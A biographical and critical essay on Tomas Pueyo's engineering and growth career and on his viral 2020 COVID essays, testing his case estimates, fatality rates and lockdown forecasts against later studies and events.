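# Tomas Pueyo: from engineer and growth executive to writer of Uncharted Territories

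## Education and career in technology companies

Tomas Pueyo is a French-Spanish engineer who worked in Silicon Valley for more than a decade, mostly on getting more people to use online products, and who now writes the newsletter Uncharted Territories. He became widely known in March 2020, when tens of millions of people read his essay "Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now". He had no background in epidemiology and says he drew on skills from his technology jobs to write it.

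### Engineering, consulting and Stanford

Pueyo has two master's degrees in engineering, one from École Centrale Paris and one from ICAI, an engineering school in Madrid, according to his *Enter the Uncharted Territories of the 21st Century*, the May 2021 post that launched the newsletter. He moved to the United States in 2008 for an MBA, according to the author biography on AbeBooks' page for *The Star Wars Rings*, and finished at Stanford's Graduate School of Business in 2010. The school's *Tomás Pueyo, MBA ’10 on His Viral Post* (2020) confirms the MBA and its year, and also lists a diploma in public management and a specialization in behavioral psychology. He also took scriptwriting classes at Stanford, he later told PolicyViz, a podcast about data visualization.

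Pueyo also worked as a consultant on mergers and acquisitions, probably before his MBA. He doesn't give dates, but his account of the years after the degree begins with video games. He told the entrepreneur Eric Ries on a podcast (Ries, in *Out of the Crisis #21*) that merger consultants have a few weeks to become expert in an unfamiliar industry, and that they learn to read data suspiciously because the other side of the deal frames every figure in its own favor.

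### Zynga, SigFig, Course Hero and Ankorstore

After Stanford, Pueyo decided that online products were the best way to have a large effect, because nothing else reached so many people. In April 2020 he told Indie Hackers, a podcast for founders of internet businesses, that he had started with video games as a kind of training. Nobody needs a game, so it has to be compelling to keep its players. A few years later he moved to a financial technology company that helped people invest, and then to education.

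He left the first two employers unnamed in that interview. The names come from a conference speaker biography, Infoshare's *Tomás Pueyo*, which lists "pivotal roles" at the game company Zynga and the investment firm SigFig, and large increases in staff, revenue and user engagement, without figures. His own profile on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, is titled *Tomas Pueyo* and lists him as vice president of growth at SigFig. He used that profile to announce a book that came out in 2017, so he was probably at SigFig around then. Neither source gives a job title or date for Zynga.

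Pueyo's time at Course Hero is much better documented. Course Hero is a website where students share study notes and other course material, which they can access by paying or by uploading material of their own. Stanford GSB and MIT Technology Review's *Radio Corona* (2020) both introduced Pueyo as its vice president of growth in spring 2020. His start date, November 2018, comes from The Post Millennial's *COVID-19 alarmist stood to profit from lockdown with his online learning company*. The article is as hostile as its title, but it seems to have had little reason to misstate the date deliberately.

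Pueyo returned to executive work soon after starting his newsletter. In the launch post of May 2021, he wrote of having been a vice president "until last year". He began working with Ankorstore that July, but made it public only when he moved to Europe for the job, as he explained in *Retail Apocalypse*, a post from about the time of the company's Series C round in January 2022. Infoshare credits him with "leading Ankorstore to a $2B Series C valuation".

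Ankorstore, based in Paris, runs an online wholesale market where independent shops order stock from brands. As its chief product officer, Pueyo decided which digital products the company would release and built the teams to make them. He wrote that his team had grown from 12 people to 60 in six months and that he expected it to reach 200 within another six. *Senior Product Designer*, an Ankorstore job advertisement, gives the company's valuation as €1.75 billion, or roughly $2 billion. It is harder to accept that Pueyo led the company to that valuation, because he had been there only about half a year when the funding round was announced. The tenfold growth in sales that he reported covered all of 2021, including the six months before he arrived. He contributed to the company's growth, but it was already growing very fast when he joined.

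In that post he still said the newsletter was not big enough to live on. That changed later, and he told PolicyViz that he had left his technology career "this year" to write full time. In the same interview he said the career had lasted around 15 years, but the post on Ankorstore gives "the last dozen years", which fits a 2010 MBA better.

Much of this record is supported only by Pueyo's own posts and by biographies from publishers and speakers' bureaus, which usually draw on what the speaker supplies. This includes the Zynga job and the claim of products marketed to "hundreds of millions of customers". The least plausible item comes from the Harry Walker Agency, a speakers' bureau, which described him as "leading a billion-dollar business inside Course Hero". Indie Hackers called Course Hero a unicorn at the time, meaning a private company worth at least a billion dollars. The bureau may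 have applied the value of the whole company to one part of it. These gaps don't make the career itself doubtful, but his job titles are better supported than the results claimed for him.

### Growth work and doubling times

Growth work means raising a product's number of users or its revenue by measuring and testing changes to it. A growth executive manages the people who do this. Pueyo described two main duties to Indie Hackers. One is the roadmap, the plan of what to build. The team lists users' problems, ranks them by how much solving each would matter and how sure the team is of that, and then ranks possible solutions by cost and benefit. The other duty is hiring and organizing the team. The job also involves strategy, which means watching competitors and where the industry is going. Pueyo says he is very bad at the creative side of marketing, such as writing copy or thinking up campaigns.

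He illustrated the method with an example from Course Hero. He argued that students pay to graduate, not to learn, since they can learn almost anything online for free. He said a quarter of students have children, and many others have jobs. A student like that may have one two-hour slot a week to study, can't get to a professor's office hours and knows few people on campus. These students need answers as soon as their questions come up, so a question-and-answer service is worth building.

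The part of the work that matters most for the later essays is arithmetic. Exponential growth is growth in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time, and the doubling time is the time it takes to double. If a product starts with N₀ users and the doubling time is T days, then after t days it has

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If a product starts with 100 users and the number doubles every 6 days, it has 200 users on day 6, 400 on day 12, 800 on day 18, 1,600 on day 24 and 3,200 on day 30. That is only about 12% growth a day, and the increase looks small for the first couple of weeks. But half of the users on day 30 arrived in the last six days, and if the pace holds, there will be 102,400 on day 60. With a doubling time of 3 days, the product would reach that number on day 30.

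An app that spreads by invitation grows exponentially because each new user can invite others, just as each new patient in an epidemic can infect others. Growth eventually slows when the app runs out of people to invite, the virus runs out of people to infect, or people change their behavior. The exponential formula is useful for projecting the next few weeks if nothing changes, but it can't predict when growth will slow.

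Pueyo told Stanford GSB that working in growth was "a critical factor" in writing the first essay. He dealt with exponential rates every day, and when he looked at the numbers after the Chinese city of Wuhan shut down, "it was clear exponential growth was going to happen". He thought most people don't grasp such growth, and that it is human not to. He also believed the San Francisco Bay Area had reacted faster than anywhere outside East Asia partly because so many people who work in growth live there.

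I would not lean on this explanation too hard, an editor might say, and Pueyo's other interviews give reasons for caution.

Pueyo told Ries that he picked up the subject on Twitter in mid-February 2020, from people like the investor Paul Graham. His job running a company's growth department probably made him quick to believe an epidemic curve that others had already pointed out, though plenty of people with the same training saw it and waited. At the end of February, he told Indie Hackers, very few technology companies in Silicon Valley were sending staff home, and he struggled to persuade his own employer to do so.

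### Stories as problem-solving

Pueyo had been writing on the side for years before the pandemic. He wrote in the launch post that by 2021 he had over 500 pages of unpublished material, including drafts of blog posts and a book he had begun on automation, AI and inequality. He had also published posts, including one on how to write and deliver a funny speech and one on skills that got nearly 300,000 views.

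Pueyo's skills post survives in a later version, *How to Become the Best in the World*. It discusses "skill stacking", the idea, which Scott Adams popularized, that being quite good at several things is easier than being the best at one, and nearly as rare. In a city of a million people, someone in the top 10% for each of six skills is one in a million, because 1,000,000 × 0.1⁶ = 1. The calculation assumes that the skills are independent, as Pueyo acknowledges. Often they aren't (good journalists tend to be good writers), and then many more people share the combination. Rarity alone is also easy to achieve, since anybody is unique if the list of skills is long enough. Pueyo's answer is to pick skills that seldom go together but help each other. In his own case, he was an engineer who learned psychology from designing products and joined the speaking club Toastmasters because public speaking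 frightened him.

Pueyo worked on storytelling longer than on any other skill. His book *The Star Wars Rings* went on sale on 19 September 2017, according to the fan site Jedi Temple Archives. In it, he argues that the Star Wars films have a "ring structure", in which the second half of a story mirrors the first. He made the general case in a TEDx talk, *Why stories captivate*.

In the talk, Pueyo joked that writing manuals divide stories into anywhere from three to 31 acts, and he proposed a simpler structure. A story states a problem, explores it, reaches an insight at the midpoint, explores that insight and then solves the problem. In *The Godfather*, Michael Corleone begins by saying that his family are crooks and he is not like them. At the midpoint he kills for the first time, and by the end he has had the family's enemies killed and is lying to his wife. Each act and scene follows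 the same ring-shaped pattern. Pueyo concluded that "stories are problem-solving" and that people evolved to love them because hearing how someone else escaped a lion is a low-risk way to learn about lions.

This is useful as a method for explaining things but weaker as a theory of all stories, because Pueyo chose the examples, and a two-hour film has enough scenes that a viewer looking for pairs can find quite a few. The evolutionary part is a plausible guess. Pueyo took a bigger risk in the book than in the talk, because he used the pattern to forecast what would happen to the main characters of *The Last Jedi* before the film came out.

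Pueyo applied his storytelling method to his work and later to his essays. He told Indie Hackers that a product plan should begin with the user's problem and an investor pitch with the customer's problem. A presentation that opens with solutions loses its audience, he said, because nobody yet knows why they should care. He said he could not have written his first COVID essay without his experience in storytelling, his work on mergers and the "viral apps" he had built ten years earlier, though he attributed a huge part of its success to luck.

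Pueyo used some standard growth techniques in the essay. Its subtitle addresses politicians, community leaders and business leaders, which he meant as a hint to everyone else to forward the piece to them. He closed with a line telling readers that sharing it might save lives. He hesitated over that line because it resembled a dark pattern, a design trick that pushes users into doing something, but he kept it because he thought that this time it was true.

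## "Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now", the essay of 10 March 2020

For about two weeks before the essay, Pueyo posted coronavirus figures on Facebook almost every day. Friends asked when companies should close their offices, and he worked out answers for the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington State. Pueyo told Ries that a friend in Paris then asked for something to convince other chief executives there. He combined the posts into one article and published it on Tuesday 10 March 2020 on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. He told the Philippine news site Rappler, in the interview *The exponential growth of a pandemic*, that he had expected 10,000 to 50,000 views.

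Pueyo (2020), in *Coronavirus*, asked how many cases there were in the reader's area, what would happen when they came to light, what the reader should do, and when. His answer to the last two questions was to keep as many people at home as possible, starting that day. He preferred Wuhan's sudden lockdown to gradual measures, because every intermediate step gives the virus more time. The aim was to reduce R, the average number of people each infected person infects, from between 2 and 3 to below 1. He called this "mitigation", but nine days later he used the word for the softer policy he was arguing against.

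### Official and true cases

The essay's argument depends on distinguishing official cases, the infections that authorities have diagnosed, from true cases, all the infections that exist. Pueyo illustrated the difference with a chart of Hubei, the province around Wuhan, using data from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. For each day, one bar shows how many people doctors diagnosed and another shows how many people's symptoms began. Doctors learned the second number only later, by asking patients when they had fallen ill.

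On 21 January there were about 100 new official cases and 1,500 new true ones. Two days later, when the authorities shut Wuhan, there were about 400 and 2,500. By 22 January the totals were 444 official cases and about 12,000 true ones, 27 times as many. New true cases peaked within days of the lockdown, but because of the lag, official cases kept rising for 12 days, so the epidemic still seemed to be growing rapidly after it had begun to shrink.

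The "true" cases in the second set of bars include only people whom doctors eventually diagnosed. They leave out anyone who had caught the virus by 22 January but did not yet have symptoms, so the real gap was wider than 27-fold. But that ratio came from one fast-growing outbreak of a disease that doctors had only just learned to diagnose, so it can't be applied to other countries. Pueyo used it mostly to answer disbelief. He thought France, with 1,400 official cases, had between 24,000 and 140,000 true ones, and he pointed out that Wuhan's gap had been about as large.

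### Estimating infections from deaths

Deaths are harder to miss than infections, so Pueyo worked backwards from them. His method comes to one line:

true cases today = (deaths ÷ fatality rate) × 2^(days from infection to death ÷ doubling time)

Pueyo took 17.3 days as the average time from infection to death. Washington's first death was on 29 February, so that person probably caught the virus around 12 February. If 1% of infected people die, one death means about 100 people had the virus at that time. On his figures, cases doubled every 6.2 days, or 2.8 times in 17.3 days. 2^(17.3/6.2) is about 7, which makes roughly 700 true cases on the day of the death. He rounded the factor up to 8 and the result to 800. He gave Rappler a version that people can do in their heads, with three weeks from infection to death and one doubling a week.

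Washington had 140 official cases and 22 deaths, from which Pueyo estimated about 16,000 true cases. However, 19 of the deaths came from a single cluster. When he counted the cluster as one death, for a total of four, his estimate fell to about 3,000. The biologist Trevor Bedford separately estimated about 1,100 by comparing mutations in samples of the virus.

Treating the cluster as one death was sensible. If the people in it were frailer than average, 19 deaths did not mean 1,900 infections. But that one judgment cut the estimate by more than 80%. Of the other changes in the table below, only a shorter doubling time makes a bigger difference:

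| Assumptions | Growth factor | True cases per death | With 22 deaths | With 4 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pueyo's (17.3 days, 1%, doubling in 6.2 days) | 7 | 700 | 15,000 | 2,800 |
| Doubling in 3 days | 54 | 5,400 | 120,000 | 22,000 |
| Fatality rate of 0.5% | 7 | 1,400 | 30,000 | 5,500 |
| 25 days from infection to death | 16 | 1,600 | 36,000 | 6,500 |

The doubling time matters most because it is in the exponent. The delay in the last row is probably closer to the truth than Pueyo's 17.3 days. *Estimating the cumulative incidence of COVID-19 in the United States* uses a study of patients in Wuhan who died on average 20.2 days after their first symptoms, and symptoms appear around five days after infection.

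The Bay Area had no deaths until 8 March, so Pueyo needed another method there. Officials were testing travelers and their contacts, so they missed nearly everyone who had caught the virus locally. When South Korea had 86 cases, 86% of them came from local spread. If the Bay Area's 86 official cases were only the 14% that did not come from local spread, the true number was about 600. This estimate is rougher than the one from deaths because it assumes that the Bay Area had the same share of local cases as South Korea.

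Professional epidemiologists were using deaths in much the same way. In *Inferring the number of COVID-19 cases from recently reported deaths*, Jombart, van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020) simulated thousands of epidemics instead of calculating one average. With a 1% fatality rate and an R of 2, a single death meant a median of 519 cases, with a 95% range from 9 to 8,325. Much of that spread is due to chance. If each case has a 1% chance of ending in death, the first death will come within the first ten cases about one time in ten, and after more than 300 cases about one time in twenty. Pueyo's 800 is well inside the range, but a single number doesn't show how wide the range is. Jombart and colleagues also warned that adding up separate estimates for each death works only if the deaths fall close together, because later ones may belong to the same outbreak.

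One of their co-authors, John Edmunds, is an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine who sat on SAGE, the group of scientists who advise the British government in emergencies. Edmunds (2023), in *First Witness Statement of Professor John Edmunds*, wrote that the method was "very useful" early on, when low and uneven testing made the official numbers "extremely unreliable" and far too optimistic.

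Later work supports the essay's main claim, that official cases were a small part of the total. *Inferring True COVID19 Infection Rates From Deaths* (McCulloh, Kiernan and Kent, 2020) also used deaths to reach that conclusion. *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections From the Reported* (Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv, 2022) estimated that unreported infections in March 2020 were at least ten times the reported cases, with an especially large gap in the United Kingdom. These studies also start from deaths, so they aren't a fully independent check, but they had much better data. Pueyo was right about the size of the gap to within an order of magnitude, which was enough for his argument. A careful reader might conclude that his local figures deserve no more weight than that.

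### Fatality rates and the cost of waiting

Pueyo defined the fatality rate as the share of people who catch the virus and then die, but he calculated it from diagnosed cases, using two ratios. Deaths divided by all cases is too low in the middle of an epidemic, because some current patients will still die. Deaths divided by closed cases (patients who have died or recovered) is too high, because deaths tend to come sooner than recoveries. The two ratios become equal once every case has closed, so he extended both and guessed where they would meet.

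He got 4.8% for Hubei, 0.9% for the rest of China, 3% to 4% for Italy and Iran, and about 0.5% for South Korea. He concluded that prepared countries would see 0.5% to 0.9% and overwhelmed ones 3% to 5%, and that acting fast would therefore cut deaths at least tenfold. The reason was hospital capacity. About 5% of cases needed intensive care and 2.5% needed equipment such as ventilators, which nobody could produce quickly. (He wrote that 100,000 infections would mean 1,000 people needing these machines, but his own percentage gives 2,500.)

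Patients surely died in Hubei and Italy for lack of care. But overwhelmed places also miss more mild cases, which raises the fatality rate among diagnosed patients even if no more people die. Pueyo had made this point about Washington, where three known cases and one death gave an absurd early rate of 33%. He didn't apply it to Hubei or Italy, so his tenfold difference in fatality rates is too large.

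The 1% fatality rate he used to estimate infections has held up better. Edmunds gave the same figure for infected people in sworn evidence, recorded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript *19 October 2023* (2023). Pueyo later told Ries that the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with a large outbreak, suggested a minimum of 0.7% to 0.8%. A rate of 3% to 5% may have been right for diagnosed patients in an overwhelmed region, but it was much too high for everyone infected.

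Pueyo based his case for acting that very day on a model with invented numbers, chosen to resemble Hubei, in which a lockdown one day later led to 40% more cases. That figure doesn't fit the rest of the essay. If cases double every 6.2 days, they grow by about 12% a day, and even a three-day doubling time means growth of only about 26%. Growth of 40% a day would mean doubling roughly every two days. A 26% increase from one day's delay would still be terrible, so his argument holds even though its most memorable number is too high.

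Pueyo also built a spreadsheet for employers, which turned estimated cases into the chance that at least one employee had the virus. If a share p of the local population has it, the chance for a company of n people is 1 − (1 − p)^n. On 12 March he put the chance at 95% for a company of 250 in central Paris. That would require about 1.2% of people there to have the virus, or some 25,000 in a city of about two million. Elsewhere in the essay he put the true number in the city in the hundreds, maybe thousands. The lower estimate may have been older, but a chief executive could not have told that from the essay.

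### Readers and reach

The essay spread far beyond Pueyo's expectations. On Tuesday 17 March he told a reporter that it had passed 37 million views, according to BuzzFeed News' *I’m Not An Epidemiologist But…*. On 19 March he raised the figure at the top of the essay to over 40 million. Stanford GSB gives 30 million for the essay's first nine days, which doesn't fit the other two figures. *Collaborating in the Time of COVID-19*, a journal article that calls the essay a "highly successful example" of informing the public, also gives 40 million, apparently from Stanford GSB.

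All these counts come from Pueyo, who took them from Medium's statistics. He probably reported them accurately, but a view is recorded when someone opens the page, whether or not they finish the essay of more than 6,000 words, and some people opened it more than once. Medium's count for the English version also leaves out readers of the translations. Volunteers translated the essay into more than 30 languages within the month, and Pueyo had to replace some of the poorer translations. The Spanish and French versions each passed a million views, he told Ries, and a newspaper told him that its German version had over two million readers.

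A content marketing firm promoting the essay sent BuzzFeed News a list of celebrities who had shared it, including the novelist Margaret Atwood, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the actor George Takei and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. When he spoke to Stanford GSB, Pueyo added the software executive Marc Benioff, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak and a former director of the World Health Organization (WHO).

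### Did the essay keep people at home?

Later in 2020 Pueyo told Ries that people in Western countries had begun to move around much less after 10 March, but added that this "might completely be a coincidence". He had made a stronger claim to Stanford GSB, saying that several governments acted on the day they received his articles, but he did not name them.

The timing is very weak evidence, because so much else happened that week. Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March. On 11 March the WHO declared a pandemic, President Trump announced a ban on most travel from Europe, the NBA suspended its season and the actor Tom Hanks said he had the virus. On 12 March, as Beale and Jones (2020) noted in *Wash Your Hands, Again*, the British government moved from trying to contain the virus to trying to delay it. In *First it came for Wuhan*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how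 the first local cases led the University of Texas to close its Austin campus and the city to suspend its schools by Friday 13 March, so people in Austin had reasons to stay home that day whether or not they had read the essay.

Separating the essay's effect from all this would require comparing places that had the same news and rules but different numbers of readers, and Pueyo offered no such comparison. He more plausibly affected particular decisions. His Paris friend wanted the essay for chief executives who could close an office the next morning, and a spreadsheet with that recommendation may well have persuaded some of them. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told BuzzFeed News that conversations on social media were teaching Americans to keep apart, since the federal government gave so little guidance. If he was right, the essay probably contributed, but nobody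 can say how much.

### The dispute over expertise

BuzzFeed News placed Pueyo among the "coronavirus influencers", people without the usual authority who had become voices on public health through Twitter. Pueyo told its reporter that he had only aggregated "the opinions of experts", and that in an emergency one should publish quickly and correct mistakes later. Racaniello was unhappy that laypeople had this role and thought most of what circulated was "garbage", but he conceded that pieces like Pueyo's were helping. People with credentials could be hasty too. Eric Feigl-Ding, an epidemiologist at Harvard, had tweeted in capital letters about an unreviewed estimate that each patient infects 3.8 others. The estimate turned out to be too high.

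Because Pueyo aggregated expert opinion, he repeated a mistake that most of the authorities were making. He wrote that droplets spread the virus within two meters and that surfaces were the worst danger beyond that. Catherine Noakes, an engineer who studies how infections spread in buildings, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that early advice had concentrated on droplets and surfaces and neglected the small particles that stay in the air.

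People told Pueyo that they should listen to epidemiologists instead of him. In MIT Technology Review's *How to make sense of all the information about coronavirus* (2020), he recalled replying "Which one?", because epidemiologists disagreed with one another. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks deferring to experts settles the matter, but a poor reason to trust Pueyo, since a reader who can't choose between two epidemiologists can't easily choose between them and a growth executive. He also argued that many epidemiologists were used to studying past outbreaks with full data, while his job was to make decisions with poor data. He said his analysis was less accurate than theirs but easier to act on.

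Pueyo's best answer was that nobody should take his word for anything, which is why he published his sources. The essay links to the spreadsheet behind his case estimates, so the sociologist Warren Pearce overstated the problem when he wrote in *What does Covid-19 mean for expertise?* that Pueyo did not publish his methods. The criticism does apply to the model of a one-day delay, which produced the doubtful 40%, because the essay doesn't link to a spreadsheet for it.

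Pueyo collected endorsements from epidemiologists in a separate article. Lashinsky and Morris (2020) report in *The overnight coronavirus expert* that Bob Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubted him at first but found the work "thoughtfully constructed and fact-based" after reading it carefully.

The sharpest confrontation came on Friday 13 March (Pearce gives the 12th), when Britain's Channel 4 News invited Pueyo and Edmunds to discuss whether the country was doing enough. The historian David Robertson quotes Edmunds at length in *The Hard Truth of Herd Immunity*, an essay in The DisInformation Chronicle. Robertson opposes lockdowns and thinks it was absurd to invite Pueyo.

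Edmunds said that the only way to stop the epidemic without herd immunity was to catch "every single case in the world", and that this had failed. The epidemic would therefore rise and fall, reaching the herd immunity threshold at its peak, when too few people could still catch the virus for it to keep growing. This is the textbook description of an unchecked epidemic. Pueyo shook his head and put his hands over his face. They also disagreed about how fast cases were doubling. Pueyo said about every three days and Edmunds said every five, although Pueyo had used 6.2 days in his essay earlier that week.

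Edmunds's group had been modeling an uncontrolled epidemic since early March and expected hundreds of thousands of deaths. He and Pueyo disagreed about timing. Pueyo remembered him advising the country to wait a little and add measures step by step. In *How 'herd immunity' can help fight coronavirus*, an interview from about the same time, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, likewise spoke of reducing the epidemic's peak.

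Pearce wrote that some viewers asked why a blogger was debating an epidemiologist, while others found Edmunds cold, or took his talk of "achieving" herd immunity to mean that the government wanted people to catch the virus. Pearce thought that experts and their defenders had dismissed an outsider too quickly, and that events had shown that Pueyo's argument was broadly right, though he didn't think bloggers were the equals of experts.

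Edmunds's own evidence supports Pueyo on the urgency. That same Friday, 13 March, SAGE concluded that Britain had more cases than it had thought, because the data reached its modelers five to seven days late. Edmunds told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the daily numbers reflected infections from perhaps two weeks earlier, and that he had felt they gave the advisers "a bit of a false sense of security". He was also the last author of a paper on estimating cases from deaths, which Jombart and colleagues released the same day.

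## "The Hammer and the Dance" and the later COVID essays

Pueyo published "Coronavirus: The Hammer and the Dance" on 19 March 2020, nine days after his first essay. By then Spain and France had ordered people to stay at home, while Britain and the United States were mostly giving advice. The new essay explained what a lockdown is for and what should follow it, which few people were telling the public. It passed ten million views, and volunteers translated it into 37 languages. Ries wrote that it was many people's introduction to how one defeats a pandemic.

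### R and the Imperial College report

R, the average number of people each infected person infects, determines how fast cases rise or fall. If g is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes, then new cases after t days are

new cases now × R^(t ÷ g)

With R at 2.4, a thousand new cases lead to 2,400 in the next round of infection and 5,760 in the one after. With R at 0.62, they lead to 620 and then 384.

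Pueyo built the essay on the distinction between mitigation and suppression in a report that Imperial College London released on 16 March. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) simulated both strategies in Britain and the United States. Mitigation slows the epidemic and lowers its peak but leaves R above 1, so the disease runs its course. Suppression pushes R below 1 so that case numbers fall. Pueyo reprinted the report's charts and wrote that it had apparently made the British and American governments change course. He agreed with its case against mitigation but disagreed about how long suppression would have to last.

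### Three options for the United States

Pueyo began with what would happen if the country did nothing. If 75% of Americans caught the virus and 4% of them died, about 10 million people would die. If only 25% fell sick and 0.6% of those died, the toll would be about 500,000. He expected the true number to lie somewhere in between. Mixing his assumptions shows how much each one matters:

| Share of Americans who become cases | 0.6% of cases die | 4% of cases die |
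|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 million | 3.3 million |
| 75% | 1.5 million | 9.9 million |

The number of cases changes the result threefold, and the fatality rate changes it nearly sevenfold. The fatality rate matters even more than this suggests, because the 25% includes only people with symptoms, and Pueyo assumed that others would catch the virus without noticing. If 75% catch it in both scenarios, the fatality rate among all infected people is only 0.2% in the low one, and the difference in fatality rates explains the entire twentyfold gap.

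His 4% was too high, because he again assumed that 5% of cases need intensive care. Ferguson and colleagues expected only about 1.3% of infected people to need critical care, and 0.9% of infected people to die if everyone who needed that care received it. If every critical patient died, their figures would give about 1.6%, or roughly 4 million American deaths. Some patients who needed only an ordinary bed would also die if hospitals collapsed. Ferguson and colleagues forecast 2.2 million deaths, without counting the effect of overwhelmed hospitals.

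Pueyo also counted deaths from other causes. American intensive care units admit 4 million people a year, of whom about 500,000 die. If a lack of beds raised that to half of the 4 million, a year-long epidemic would add 1.5 million deaths.

Mitigation would not prevent the collapse. In the simulations by Ferguson and colleagues, the best mix of home isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70 cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds and halved deaths, but demand still reached eight times the available capacity. Pueyo also objected that mitigation relies on herd immunity, which fails if the virus changes enough to infect people again. A mitigated epidemic would infect hundreds of millions of people, giving the virus many more chances to mutate. He thought COVID-19 might come back every year like influenza, but many times deadlier.

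To model suppression, he ran an online epidemic calculator with R at 0.62 and a fatality rate of 0.6%, assuming hospitals would keep working. It projected about 3,000 deaths in the first wave. (The main text gives the fatality rate as 0.9%, which would raise the total to about 4,500.) With R at 0.98, the calculator projected 15,000 deaths.

These numbers depend heavily on how many people are already infected when the lockdown starts, because deaths rise almost in proportion to that number. Pueyo assumed 32,000 cases, three times the official count. With the 27-fold ratio he had found in Hubei, the United States would have started with nearly 290,000 cases and had about 27,000 deaths. That is still far below a million, so suppression remains the best of the three options, but "thousands" was optimistic given his own evidence.

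### How the strategy was supposed to work

Pueyo thought governments hesitated because they feared that a lockdown would last for months, wreck the economy, and only postpone the deaths.

He answered the last fear with what he called the value of time. A few weeks of low case numbers would let hospitals recover, factories make masks and ventilators, and health departments set up mass testing and contact tracing (finding and quarantining the people each patient has met). Researchers would learn how the virus spreads and which measures work, and might find a treatment. Later infections are less dangerous because doctors are better prepared. This is the best argument in the essay, and it holds even if the lockdown doesn't end the epidemic.

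His answer about length was that the Hammer would take "weeks, not months". In Hubei, he wrote, the outbreak was under control after about five weeks and new diagnoses had slowed to a trickle after seven. Whether other places could match that depended on how far they could push R down. Using the 6.5 days that Ferguson and colleagues assumed between one infection and the next, the formula above gives the time needed to cut new cases by 99%:

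| R during the lockdown | Time to cut new cases by 99% |
|---|---|
| 0.32 (Pueyo's figure for Wuhan) | 4 weeks |
| 0.5 | 6 weeks |
| 0.62 (Pueyo's American scenario) | 9 weeks |
| 0.8 | 19 weeks |
| 0.9 | 41 weeks |

Pueyo thought that Western countries might need to reduce the virus's reproduction number only to 0.5 or 0.6. The Hammer lasts around two months at that level and more than four at 0.8, which still counts as suppression.

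The Dance would continue until there was a vaccine or an effective treatment. In this phase R only has to stay below 1, rather than near zero, so governments can drop the most expensive measures. Pueyo illustrated this by breaking down the 2.5 infections that an average patient causes by day of illness. Mass testing can prevent some of the infections that happen before symptoms appear. Isolating people as soon as they feel ill prevents most of the later ones, and masks and handwashing reduce the number on every day. People have to meet less often only if all this fails, and then a ban on large events costs much less than closing schools.

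Pueyo advised governments to estimate how much each measure lowers R and what it costs, then choose the cheapest set that keeps R below 1. This was also his answer to concerns about the economy. His example used invented numbers, as he acknowledged, because nobody had real ones. He had ranked projects by cost and benefit at Course Hero, and the method is a sensible way to organize the problem, but without real numbers a minister in March 2020 couldn't use it to decide whether to open the schools.

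### The forecasts and what happened

Wuhan stayed closed for 76 days. France lifted its first stay-at-home order after eight weeks, and non-essential shops in England reopened after twelve. In May the British government estimated that R was between 0.5 and 0.9, which meant that getting rid of the virus could take anywhere from six weeks to most of a year of lockdown. So "weeks, not months" was roughly right for France's first order but wrong for England's.

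Pueyo's forecast for the Dance was further off. He expected life to return to "close to normal", but France locked down again at the end of October 2020 and England in November and January, and England kept legal limits on social contact until July 2021. In the Imperial report, Ferguson and colleagues had warned that infections would rebound quickly once measures ended and that governments might have to switch distancing on and off for 18 months or more, which fits what happened in Europe much better. Pueyo had fairly complained that the report ignored contact tracing. He was wrong to say it also ignored the effect of big crowds, because the report considered a ban on mass gatherings and predicted that it would do little.

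The Dance made second waves likely because a government that keeps R as close to 1 as it can, to spare the economy, has no margin for error. If R drifts up to 1.2, cases double in under four weeks. If a variant that spreads 50% more easily arrives when R is 0.9, R becomes 1.35 and cases double in about two weeks. Something like this happened in Britain in late 2020 with the Alpha variant.

Pueyo deserves credit for taking mutation seriously when many people assumed that one infection would give lasting immunity. COVID-19 did become a recurring disease, though vaccines and earlier infections have made it much less deadly than he feared. But the risk of mutation was never a strong reason for one country to choose suppression, since variants that arose elsewhere could still reach it.

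The United States passed 100,000 COVID deaths in late May 2020 and had about 1.1 million by the spring of 2023. The later total falls between Pueyo's two figures for doing nothing, but it doesn't confirm them, because the country took substantial measures against the virus and vaccinated most adults.

Time did prove valuable. Chloroquine, one of the drugs he mentioned, failed, but in June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Vaccinations began in December, sooner than almost anyone had predicted. New Zealand, Taiwan and South Korea kept infections low until most of their people had been vaccinated, and had far fewer deaths per person than the United States. All three had large outbreaks in 2022, when the Omicron variant arrived. China gave up suppression that December.

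### Criticism of the strategy and Pueyo's replies

Some early readers doubted that the West could copy East Asia. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter praised the essay as the first decent attempt to say what comes after a lockdown, but thought that South Korea and Singapore were poor comparisons because they were better equipped. Pueyo had tried to answer this objection in the essay, arguing that South Korea was a democracy and had controlled its outbreak without keeping people at home, so Western countries with strict lockdowns could "definitely" do the same within weeks. This doesn't follow, because much of South Korea's outbreak ran through one church whose members officials could find, and the country had test kits and a working tracing system at the start. A country without such a system would still have to build one in the time a lockdown gave it.

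About three years into the pandemic, Pueyo's *What Most People Still Get Wrong About COVID Management* put most of the blame on leaders. Western governments had been willing to shut down whole economies, he wrote, but never seriously considered tracing contacts by phone, because voters had learned to see privacy as always good. He repeated that if one country has done something, it must be possible, but conceded that most countries would struggle to close their borders as fully as Taiwan did. His strategy now required unusually good leaders, which made it less practical than the one he offered in 2020.

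The second main criticism concerns cost. Ferguson and colleagues had warned that suppression carried "enormous social and economic costs" that might themselves damage health, but left those costs out of their analysis. Pueyo later replied that people should judge a decision by what its makers knew at the time. In March 2020, nobody knew whether the virus would kill 1% or 5% of those infected, or whether it would harm children. He argued that a total lockdown was necessary to find out, and that lockdowns had become "much less useful" by April or May, when much of this was clear.

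A sympathetic critic might find no better defense of the first lockdown than "The Hammer and the Dance" but still say that it offers little support for the later lockdowns.

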